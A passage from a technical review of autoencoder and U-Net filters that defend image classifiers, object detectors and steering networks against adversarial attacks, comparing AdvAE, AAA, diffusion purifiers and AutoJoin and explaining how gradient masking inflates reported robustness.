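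On ImageNet, Liao and colleagues found that a bottleneck autoencoder lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%, while a U-Net lowered it only to 75.3%. The U-Net's direct connections let details such as the exact position of an edge bypass the bottleneck. Their U-Net also estimates only the attacker's change and subtracts it from the input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the image. AdvAE's CIFAR-10 filter reconstructs the image with five encoder layers that widen from 32 to 512 channels and five decoder layers that narrow to the three colour channels.

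These connections can also carry the attacker's change around the bottleneck. When Liao and colleagues trained both designs on pixel error and tested them against oblivious attacks at 4/255, the classifier had 51.4% accuracy behind the bottleneck autoencoder and 20.0% behind the U-Net. Adversarial training seems to remove this disadvantage. Cann and colleagues tried both designs in their PGD loop and found similar robustness, with better clean accuracy for the U-Net. The method doesn't require compression, since the middle of AdvAE's MNIST filter holds 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 numbers, twice the number of pixels in the image.

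### One filter for several models

A filter trained with one classifier learns to correct that classifier's peculiarities along with weaknesses that most classifiers share. Cann and colleagues argue that this limits its use elsewhere, and that training with several classifiers should favour the shared weaknesses. Li and colleagues do this by adding up the objectives for k frozen classifiers F₁ to Fₖ:

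min over φ of Σᵢ E [ max over δ in S of L(Fᵢ(G(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(G(x), x) ]

The maximum is inside the sum, so each classifier gets its own attack. AAA instead picks one classifier at random, trains the filter against it for a while, then picks again. Its CIFAR-10 group was a deliberate mix of a ResNet, a VGG-19 and a small network with four convolutional layers. Cann and colleagues compute a single attack that raises the average loss over the group.

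Training a filter with more classifiers can improve the accuracy of classifiers that were absent from training. In Li and colleagues' MNIST test, training with three convolutional networks instead of one raised the clean accuracy of the unfamiliar fully connected network from 79.7% to 95.0%. Cann and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 filters with a VGG16, a design that was absent from training. Its clean accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of training classifiers from one to six, but its robust accuracy levelled off at about three classifiers.

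Vaishnavi and colleagues want a filter that works with any model for a given task, and they list three properties it must have:

- Unintrusive: the defence leaves the model's weights, layers and input size unchanged.
- Transferable: the same filter gives similar robustness to every model in a set, without modification.
- Black-box compatible: the defence needs nothing from a model except its output decisions.

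"Black-box" here describes what the defender knows about the model, and the attackers in their tests still had full access. AAA is unintrusive by design and transfers among the classifiers it trains with, but it protected an unfamiliar classifier only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not on CIFAR-10. Even on those two datasets, the training used the gradients of other classifiers. Cann and colleagues' 37.7% shows that some transfer is possible on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy in that test was only 58.9%.

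A defender who can't see inside F can get a gradient in two ways. One is to train the filter on substitute models. Salman and colleagues trained filters on public ImageNet classifiers, then used the filters to protect the image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without knowing which models those services ran. They trained against random Gaussian noise because their robustness guarantee comes from a vote over many noisy copies of each image.

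The other way is to estimate the gradient from queries. Vaishnavi and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. The defender slightly changes one value of the filtered image, queries F again and divides the change in the loss by the change to that value. Repeating this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 queries. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, reduced this to 192 by placing an autoencoder between the filter and F. They treated its decoder as part of the black box and varied only the 192 numbers in the bottleneck.

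They also trained on Gaussian noise, so neither study shows that PGD training works through a black box. Estimated gradients lowered accuracy on larger images. At 96 by 96 pixels, clean accuracy was 45.7% with estimated gradients and 54.3% with true gradients. A 640-by-640 camera frame has 44 times as many values as those images. *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023) trains a U-Net directly from queries, but reports better results when it adds an autoencoder.

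### When the protected model detects or steers

AdvAE and AAA protected only classifiers of small images, and Cann and colleagues left reuse for object detection to future work. The same training step works for any differentiable F, but the loss has to change. A detector's loss adds up errors in labels, confidence scores and box positions, and PGD can attack the total or a single part, such as the confidence that any object is present. Detectors usually finish by discarding overlapping boxes, but this step has no useful gradient, so training has to use the raw candidate boxes. For a steering network with a recorded angle s, a natural choice is L = (F(G(x + δ)) − s)², which grows as the attack pushes the predicted angle away from s in either direction.

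There is some evidence that a filter can protect a network with continuous outputs. Zhang and colleagues put their filter in front of a network that reconstructs MNIST digits from incomplete measurements. An L2 attack of size 1 raised the unprotected network's error from 0.112 to 0.346. With the filter, the error rose only from 0.141 to 0.164.

A developer without labels can train the filter to make F(G(x + δ)) match F(x), the model's output for the clean frame. This suits driving footage, most of which is unlabeled. However, it also trains the filter to preserve the model's mistakes, such as a stop sign that the detector misses in the clean frame.

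Pixel reconstruction terms give small objects in a large image almost no protection unless the developer gives those objects extra weight. A distant sign 16 pixels square covers 256 of the 409,600 pixels in a 640-by-640 frame. If the filter erased it, with an error of half the brightness range at every value, the frame's mean squared error would rise by only 0.00016. A barely visible error of 8/255 across the whole frame would add 0.00098, six times as much. The detector's own loss therefore has to provide most of the protection for small objects.

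The filter must also preserve different things for different networks. A classifier usually gives the same label if the filter moves the sign slightly, but a detector has to locate the sign. If the filter shifts a 16-pixel sign two pixels sideways and two pixels down, the detector's box shifts with it, and its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) falls to 62%. A steering network needs the edges of the lane in the right place, and a small error in the same direction in every frame can add up to a drift across the road. If one filter serves a detector, a depth network and a steering network, the developer can add their losses together, as Li and colleagues do for classifiers, but has to decide how many degrees of steering error count as much as a missed sign.

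## How well do these filters hold up against white-box and black-box attacks?

Most published filters stop attackers who don't know a filter is in use, but nearly all the filters that came before AdvAE and AAA failed once attackers took them into account.

### Why the early filters failed

*MagNet* (2017) describes a defence built from autoencoders trained only on clean images. Some reject any image they reproduce badly, and others rebuild the images that remain. The developers tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error, and MagNet rejected or correctly classified over 99% of the altered images. But this attacker was oblivious to the defence. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker who knows MagNet's design but not its weights. They trained 32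 autoencoders of their own, looked for changes that fooled all of them, and submitted the results to MagNet. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.30 without a defence to 0.45 with MagNet, still within RobustBench's budget of 0.5. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that even an oblivious attacker can beat MagNet by measuring changes with the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute sizes.

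Athalye and Carlini (2018) report in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that white-box PGD broke the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a filter that Liao and colleagues had trained on fixed examples. The attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% at 4/255 and could make the system output any label the attackers chose. The same filter had performed well against transfer attacks in the contest it won (*CAAD 2018*, 2018), so a good black-box result is weak evidence of white-box robustness.

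To an attacker who has both sets of weights, a filter and a classifier are one larger network, and training these filters did nothing to make that network robust. Testing against an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about the filter, can make a filter look invulnerable when it only makes attacks somewhat harder. Take the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1), and suppose a crude blurring filter replaces both inputs with their average. It turns (0.6, 0.3) into (0.45, 0.45), and the score is 0.45. An oblivious attacker lowers the first input and raises the second by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged, so the attack fails at any size. An attacker who knows about the filter lowers both inputs, and the answer becomes wrong once each has fallen by more than 0.45. Without the filter, a change of just over 0.3 was enough.

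A filter can enlarge the attacker's change to an image. Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a filter that learns to make attacked images look clean to a second network. APE-GAN increased the average distance between their attacked images and the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. Zhou and colleagues measured a larger increase, from an average L1 distance of 7.5 before filtering to 18.7 after.

### Gradient masking and the tests that expose it

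Defense-GAN, another early filter, uses a generative model of clean digits. It runs 200 steps of gradient descent to find a generated digit close to the input, then passes that digit to the classifier. A PGD attacker has to backpropagate through all 200 steps. If each step shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than a billionth of it reaches the image, and rounding errors can be larger than what is left.

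This is gradient masking. The errors are still there, but the usual attacks can't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients: an operation such as rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the filter normally but, on the backward pass, substitutes a smooth approximation, often by pretending that the filter returned its input unchanged. This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
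- Stochastic gradients: the defence alters each image at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence repeats a calculation many times. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop, or uses BPDA.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly. PixelDefend, a filter based on another generative model, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Defense-GAN kept 55% on MNIST, probably because its search for the closest image its generative model can produce is inexact. Athalye and colleagues found that the model can itself produce digits that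 fool the classifier, and a perfect search would return those digits unchanged, reducing accuracy to 0%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its published claims.

They also list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
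- An attack with no size limit doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a smoothing step that deliberately blocks gradients and still mistakenly counts the resulting gain in accuracy as robustness, although BPDA was designed to get around this kind of obstacle.

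Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which has become a standard test. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The first climbs the cross-entropy loss, which has a blind spot. If the correct label's score is 20 higher than any other, its probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero and PGD stops moving. The second version climbs a different loss:

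DLR = −(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the network's score for the correct label, z_o is the highest score for any other label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence can't mask the network's gradients. One network in their tests had 89.5% accuracy against the first version and 0.0% against the second. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, without using gradients.

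Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, falling from 47.0% to 44.0%. PGD alone therefore estimates robustness fairly well for some adversarially trained networks but very badly for other defences.

### AdvAE's results

Li and colleagues tested AdvAE against all three kinds of attacker. The L2 attack in the table is the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the PGD attack uses a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

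| System and attacker | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, L2 | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with no defence, white-box | 10.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| AdvAE, oblivious | 62.8% | 62.7% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| AdvAE, black-box | 60.9% | 61.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| AdvAE, white-box | 43.6% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| HGD, white-box | 9.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, white-box | 48.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

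Under white-box PGD, AdvAE is much more accurate than HGD, which does no better than having no filter. This is good evidence for recomputing the attack during training. AdvAE also comes within five points of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without changing the classifier. Most of that gap comes from AdvAE's lower clean accuracy (63.5% versus 71.1%), since both systems keep about 68% of their clean accuracy under attack.

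The oblivious and black-box figures for CIFAR-10 are also close to 63.5%, so these attacks do almost no damage beyond what the filter does by itself. The unprotected classifier gets 89.2% of clean images right, so the filter lowers accuracy by 25.7 points on clean images and raises it by 33.2 points on those under white-box PGD. Average accuracy therefore improves only if attackers alter more than 44% of all images. Average accuracy doesn't capture the possibility that an attacker may choose the moments when an error is most dangerous, but few developers would accept a sign classifier that misreads one sign in three when nobody is attacking it.

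The black-box test was fairly weak. The attacker started with 150 images, trained a substitute model on labels obtained by querying the protected system, and transferred attacks from the substitute to that system. Li and colleagues did not try an attack like Square Attack, which uses the system's scores directly.

The L2 results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues give no limit on the size of the change. If there was none, any classifier's accuracy should fall to near zero. The 0.2% on CIFAR-10 would then be a poor measure of how hard the filter was to beat, and the average size of the change would be a better one. By the same reasoning, the 82.7% on MNIST may mean that the attack stopped too early, which is the third warning sign. The same may be true of adversarial training's 93.0%.

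The CIFAR-10 comparison with adversarial training is imprecise. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone is about three points either way, and they reported only one training run. Their PGD test also used the same ten steps of 2/255 as the training, so a longer or better attack could lower the 43.6%.

### AAA's results

Vaishnavi and colleagues used a somewhat stronger test, with 20 PGD steps and ten random restarts. They trained one filter for three frozen CIFAR-10 classifiers and compared it with adversarially training each classifier separately.

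| Classifier | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, AAA | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.49% | 80.06% | 45.89% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 71.95% | 78.22% | 39.73% | 42.94% |
| Small convolutional network | 69.48% | 79.60% | 36.40% | 45.16% |

On the ResNet, the strongest of the three classifiers, the filter roughly matches adversarial training. On the two weaker classifiers, it does better both in clean accuracy, by up to ten points, and in accuracy under attack. The paper's introduction reports average gains of 8.2 points in clean accuracy and 6.2 points under attack, but the averages over these three classifiers are 5.0 and 3.8.

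The gains come partly from capacity, since a small network with a U-Net in front of it is much larger than the small network alone. The three robust accuracies with AAA are also close, which suggests the filter supplies most of the robustness. A fairer comparison would adversarially train a network as large as the filter and classifier combined. The filter is still useful to a developer who has several weak classifiers and can't replace them.

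AAA's clean accuracy of about 80% is much higher than AdvAE's 63.5%, although both filters are U-Nets trained on the same attack. The papers used different classifiers, and AdvAE had an additional loss term, so the results don't show which of these caused the gap.

Vaishnavi and colleagues also tested ordinary image faults with CIFAR-10-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the dataset. Earlier work had found that defences based on masked gradients do not help with Gaussian noise, so this test is a useful indirect check for masking. On the ResNet, AAA and adversarial training changed accuracy by similar amounts. On the other two classifiers AAA did better, and where adversarial training made a corruption more harmful, AAA either reduced accuracy by less or improved it. This may be the more valuable result for driving, because cars meet fog far more often than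 attackers. But it doesn't rule out masking, because a filter can remove ordinary noise and still hide its gradients from an attacker.

### Protecting a classifier the filter has never met

The next results are for a fully connected classifier that took no part in the filter's training. The attacks are again white-box.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
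|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial training of this classifier | 93.3% | 71.8% | 79.1% | 61.3% |
| AAA filter trained with other classifiers | 98.1% | 85.3% | 74.4% | 49.7% |

The filter beats adversarial training on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST its accuracy is 11.6 points lower under attack and it loses more clean accuracy. AdvAE's MNIST results are very similar. When trained with three convolutional networks, AdvAE gave a fully connected network that it had not trained with 85.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, up from 71.8% when trained with one.

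Under L2 attack, AAA kept 76.6% accuracy on MNIST and 62.7% on Fashion-MNIST, well above adversarial training's 26.6% and 24.5%. Vaishnavi and colleagues counted only changes with an L2 norm below 3, and ran the attack with one fixed balance between causing an error and keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally searches for the best balance, so these figures may be too high.

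MNIST is probably too easy to be a good test of transfer. A version of the filter trained only to restore pixels, with no classification loss, still gave the unfamiliar classifier 82.2% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, but 28.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues could not transfer the protection to an unfamiliar classifier at all, and Li and colleagues did not try. The main practical promise of these filters is that a developer could train one and place it in front of any model, but in both papers the evidence for this comes only from small greyscale images.

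### Later adversarially trained filters

AdvAE and AAA both date from 2019, before AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a similar filter of their own, JATP, in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier already made robust with TRADES. Under attack, the classifier had 44.1% accuracy with no filter. Adding HGD, an older filter retrained for this classifier on attacks that ignored the filter, cut accuracy to 17.4%, and two other older filters did about as badly. With JATP, which was trained on attacks against the filter and classifier together, accuracy was 43.3%. Training the filter this way avoided most of the loss seen with the older filters, but JATP still didn't improve a classifier that was already robust. A carmaker that can retrain its classifier to be robust therefore has little reason to add a filter.

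Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, report much higher figures. Researchers now usually call these filters purifiers. Their system adds noise to the image and hides random patches, and a pretrained filter fills in what is missing. They then fine-tune the filter on adversarial examples while keeping the classifier frozen. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 44.7% to 59.2% for an autoencoder and from 59.6% to 72.9% for a generative filter, with 90.6% clean accuracy. With a larger classifier, the generative filter reached 76.4%, compared with 75.3% for the best model on RobustBench.

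That result is surprising for a filter fine-tuned only on FGSM examples, and the randomness of its noise and patches is a reason to doubt it. AutoAttack can average over random draws, but it has still overstated the robustness of other random filters. The clearest cases involve diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image in many small steps. These filters first add enough random noise to mask the attacker's change, then remove the noise. DiffPure, the best-known example, uses no adversarial training and had a reported accuracy of 70.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

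Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, retested DiffPure and several other filters. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so DiffPure's developers had computed gradients with a numerical solver, which can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim ran the gradient through a version of the process with fewer steps and averaged it over 20 random draws. Under 200-step PGD, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the solver to 46.8% with the new gradients. AutoAttack had left accuracy at 63.6%. GDMP, another diffusion filter, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%, and DISCO, a non-diffusion filter, fell from 47.2% to zero. Lin and colleagues' filters need the same test, on more than the 512 images used in the original evaluation.

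BPDA works poorly against diffusion filters because it usually assumes that the filter barely changes its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion filters alter even clean images considerably. The averaging filter does too, so an attacker using BPDA would lower the first input and raise the second, which is the one change that has no effect. Better attacks need a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real*, an attack on a simplified diffusion filter with only nine steps took two days on two large graphics processors. It started from 64 correctly classified images and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. Few developers will run such a test on every new filter, so published figures for diffusion filters deserve more suspicion than those for a plain autoencoder.

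Researchers have begun to train diffusion filters adversarially too. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) had called this computationally prohibitive and steered the denoising process instead. By July 2026, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) had reported a fine-tuned filter with 36.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet, the best among the methods it compared. The filter was fine-tuned with one classifier and then protected two others, including a ResNet-50, without retraining. AAA could not achieve this kind of transfer on CIFAR-10. The result makes the original promise look more realistic, although an independent attack like Lee and Kim's could still lower the figures.

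Speed is another obstacle for cars, because ordinary diffusion filters run a large network many times per image. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) cuts this to one step, which takes 0.1 seconds for an ImageNet picture. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time. Against an attack designed for diffusion filters, robust accuracy ranged from 34.1% with one classifier to 53.9% with another. The higher figure was 8.8 points above DiffPure's with the same classifier. The single step involves no randomness, which makes the filter easier to test properly.

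## What have autoencoder defences achieved on driving tasks?

AdvAE and AAA protected classifiers of small images. On driving tasks, researchers have put autoencoders in front of segmentation networks, sign classifiers and object detectors, and have built one into a steering network. These autoencoders often help against noise and poor image quality, and sometimes against attacks computed in advance. But most early filters failed against attackers who could target the filter and the network it protected together, and none of the driving results clearly comes from such a test.

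### Filters for noisy camera images

*DriveGuard* (Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2021) presents a filter for defending against an intruder who can alter a car's camera feed but may know nothing about the network that reads it, and uses it to protect DeepLabv3, a segmentation network. The attacks add random noise, lines and blank patches without searching for the change that would do the most harm. At the highest setting, one type of noise replaces 40% of the pixels with very dark or very bright ones, and up to 49 lines or patches cover parts of the frame.

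The training images were street photographs from Cityscapes, a standard dataset, and frames from the CARLA driving simulator that included rain, sunset and night. The filter learned to restore degraded frames. One frame in four stayed clean so that the filter would also learn to leave good images unchanged. The loss combined squared pixel error with structural similarity (SSIM) and did not involve DeepLabv3. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the image.

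DeepLabv3 labelled 52.9% of pixels correctly on CARLA frames filtered by a plain autoencoder trained on squared error, averaged over five noise levels (including no noise). Adding direct connections like those in a U-Net raised this average to 57.1%, adding SSIM to the loss raised it to 61.5%, and also giving the autoencoder the previous frame raised it to 67.9%. With this last version, accuracy was 74.9% on clean frames, the same as with no autoencoder, and stayed above 60% under the most extreme noise.

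The plain autoencoder had little advantage over much simpler tools. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours and needs no training, gave almost the same pixel accuracy (52.8%) and a better overlap between predicted and true regions (0.248 against 0.202). The best autoencoder reached an overlap of 0.302, which is still low, partly because DeepLabv3 performs poorly in simulated bad weather even without an attack.

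Pixel error was a poor guide to the output's usefulness, as Liao and colleagues had found with classifiers. Training on SSIM alone left more squared error than training on squared error alone, but gave higher pixel accuracy (61.2% compared with 57.1%).

Using the previous frame helped most with blank patches. If a patch covers a lane marking in the current frame, the filter can fill in the marking from the previous one, which none of the single-frame versions managed. This works only if the earlier frame shows what the patch hides, so it would not help with a sticker on a stop sign, which covers the same part of the sign in every frame.

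Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, tried a much simpler filter with YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. Their attack adds Perlin noise, a random pattern that graphics programmers use to imitate natural textures. The noise shifts brightness values by up to 30 out of 255, almost four times the usual limit of 8/255, but the attack does not use the detector's weights or outputs. They trained the filter, which has a single encoding layer, to reproduce 18,135 clean vehicle images from COCO and tested the defence on 999 others.

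| Images given to YOLOv5 | mAP | Average precision at 50% overlap | Average precision at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, then filtered | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The noise lowered mAP by 0.125, and the filter recovered only 0.006 of that, or about 5%. At 75% overlap, where a predicted box has to fit the object closely, the filter made the detector slightly worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to fine detail lost in reconstruction. They did not report how the filter affects clean images, so we don't know whether it would make detection worse in ordinary driving.

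The training explains much of this weak result, because it included no noisy images. The filter's design also doesn't force it to discard anything. A 400-by-400 colour image has 480,000 values, while the middle of this autoencoder holds 200 × 200 × 32 = 1.28 million, so the noise can pass straight through. Song and colleagues suggest using a U-Net and a loss based on the detector's internal layers, and acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows about the filter.

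### Filters trained on attacked images

A filter can learn more about an attack if its training includes attacked images. Researchers tried this in 2025 on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a dataset of about 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Their classifier recognised 98.8% of clean test signs, but only 25.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.1 (about 26/255). They trained a convolutional autoencoder to turn attacked signs back into clean ones and placed it in front of the classifier. It raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points against FGSM, at ε = 0.04, and about 30 points against PGD, at ε = 0.03 (close to 8/255). The researchers concluded that this was not enough protection for a car.

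They called these attacks white-box but computed them on the classifier alone, so in this report's terms the attacker was oblivious. That may explain why the filter did better against PGD, the stronger attack. PGD fits its changes closely to one network, and a filter that alters the image slightly may spoil that fit.

The same researchers also used autoencoders to detect attacks. One learned to reproduce only clean signs and raised an alarm when it reproduced a sign badly. At ε = 0.1 it caught 93.9% of attacked signs, and 94.9% of its alarms were correct, but it did not work at small values of ε. Another learned to reproduce the activity in the classifier's last convolutional layer instead of the image. Its detection rate rose from 72% to 100% as the attacks grew larger, but it raised an alarm for about 70% of clean signs.

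The researchers consider a 70% false-alarm rate acceptable because a false alarm only makes the car act cautiously, for example by asking the driver to take over, but such a high rate is hard to accept. A detector that flagged 70% of signs at random would catch 70% of attacks, so a detection rate of 72% is hardly better than chance. Even if the detector caught every attack, the car would have about 700 false alarms for each real one if one sign in a thousand had been attacked.

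*Preprocessing-based Adversarial Defense for Object Detection via Feature Filtration* (2024) presents a filter for object detectors. The filter is trained on clean and attacked images with a second network, the critic. The critic compares the encoder's codes for the two kinds of image, and the encoder learns to remove the differences the critic finds. The decoder then rebuilds a clean image from the code and passes it to the detector. The critic is needed only during training.

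Matching the two sets of codes overall does not guarantee that each attacked image gets the right code. For example, if an attack swapped the codes of stop signs and speed-limit signs, and both signs were equally common, the full collection of codes would not change and the critic could not detect the swap. The reconstruction therefore has to tie each code to its own image.

The paper reports significant gains for several detectors on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, including cars and people. It calls the test attacks "unseen", meaning that the filter was not trained on them. An unseen attack can still be designed by someone who doesn't know the filter exists.

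### AutoJoin: a decoder that leaves after training

Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, put the autoencoder inside the network that steers the car. They treat most of the steering network as an encoder and its last layers as a steering head, then attach a decoder to the encoder's output. Training works like this:

1. Take a clean camera image and choose one of 15 alterations. Twelve of them raise or lower the red, green, blue, hue, saturation or brightness values. The others are noise, blur and lens distortion.
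2. Draw the strength of the alteration at random between zero and a limit c, and apply it.
3. Pass the altered image through the encoder. The decoder tries to rebuild the clean image from the result, and the steering head predicts the steering angle from it.
4. Add the two errors together and update the encoder, decoder and steering head.
5. After each pass through the training set (an epoch), raise c by 0.1 if the loss has fallen.

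The limit c starts at zero, so the network begins with clean images and meets stronger alterations as it improves. Researchers call this a curriculum. The joint loss is:

L = λ₁ · ℓ₂(x′, x) + λ₂ · ℓ₁(a, a*)

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the decoder's reconstruction, a is the predicted angle and a* is the recorded angle. ℓ₂ is a squared error and ℓ₁ is an absolute error. Steering had ten times the weight of reconstruction on three of the four datasets, and one tenth of its weight on the fourth, Waymo.

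Training to reduce the reconstruction error teaches the encoder to keep the content of the scene and ignore the alteration. The developers then remove the decoder, and the car runs the original steering network with no extra computation, whereas an ordinary filter would have to process every frame while the car is driving.

AutoJoin's alterations are large. At strength 0.5, darkening turns a red value of 200 into 100, far outside a budget of 8/255. But AutoJoin applies the same rule to every pixel and doesn't search for the most damaging alteration. It is therefore not adversarial training by the definition used here, although Villarreal and colleagues call it that.

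The method they set out to beat is closer to adversarial training. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) make altered copies of the whole training set at several strengths, spaced using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how different two sets of images look to a pretrained network. Before each round, they test the current steering network on the copies, pick the most harmful strength for each of nine types of alteration, and train on those nine copies plus the clean set. A final stage uses only clean images. This has the min-max form of Mądry and colleagues' objective, but the inner step picks one strength per alteration type for the whole dataset from a short list, whereas PGD chooses a separate change for every value in every image.

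### How well AutoJoin steers

Villarreal and colleagues measured accuracy as the average share of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees of the recorded angle. The score is lenient, since a network that is ten degrees off on every image gets 50%. "Single" images have one alteration of the kind used in training, and "combined" images have several at once. "Unseen" images have effects absent from training, such as fog, snow and motion blur. The team used a small steering network designed by Nvidia for the first two datasets and the larger ResNet-50 for the others.

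| Dataset | Training | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | Ordinary | 86.2% | 66.2% | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| | Shen et al. | 87.4% | 84.7% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| | AutoJoin | 89.5% | 86.9% | 64.7% | 81.9% |
| A2D2 (Audi) | Ordinary | 78.0% | 61.5% | 43.1% | 59.4% |
| | Shen et al. | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| | AutoJoin | 84.7% | 83.7% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| Honda | Ordinary | 92.9% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 69.9% |
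| | Shen et al. | 97.1% | 93.1% | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| | AutoJoin | 96.5% | 94.6% | 70.7% | 91.9% |
| Waymo | Ordinary | 61.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 57.7% |
| | Shen et al. | 64.8% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| | AutoJoin | 64.9% | 63.8% | 58.7% | 64.2% |

AutoJoin improves on ordinary training everywhere, including on clean images, where PGD training usually reduces accuracy. Its lead over the older method, by Shen and colleagues, is less certain. On SullyChen, they reported average gains over ordinary training of 23.9 points for single alterations, 22.1 for combined ones and 13.8 for unseen ones, but in the table their method gains only 18.5, 15.2 and 11.1. AutoJoin gains 20.7, 26.2 and 14.5, so against the original figures it would lose on single alterations and lead by only 0.7 points on unseen ones. The baselines and test images may not match exactly, so it is hard to say which comparison is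 fairer.

The decoder contributes surprisingly little. Without it, accuracy on SullyChen was 88.3% on clean images, 85.8% on single alterations, 63.0% on combined ones and 81.1% on unseen ones. Adding the decoder raised these figures by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the defence achieved about 94% of its improvement on altered images without it. The decoder's gain may be partly chance, because a small change in another setting shifted accuracy by similar or larger amounts. Changing the maximum strength of the alterations by a tenth in either direction lowered accuracy on single alterations by 1.4 to 2.3 points and raised it on combined ones by 2.5 to 3.1.

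AutoJoin's curriculum, which starts with easy images, may help steering far more than denoising does. In Villarreal and colleagues' later version of the paper, a steering network trained on the same 15 alterations at random strengths, but without the rest of AutoJoin, reached 78.2% on clean images and 74.9% on single alterations. AutoJoin without its decoder scored about ten points higher on both. This comparison assumes that the curriculum is the main difference between the two runs.

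Villarreal and colleagues also tried training the steering head on the decoder's reconstructions. When this extra loss term had most of the weight, clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.3% on SullyChen and from 96.5% to 51.3% on Honda. They suspect that the reconstructions lack information needed for steering. That would be a problem for filters, which pass only reconstructions to the driving network. But the network was also trained mainly on reconstructions and tested on ordinary images, and this mismatch could explain part of the fall.

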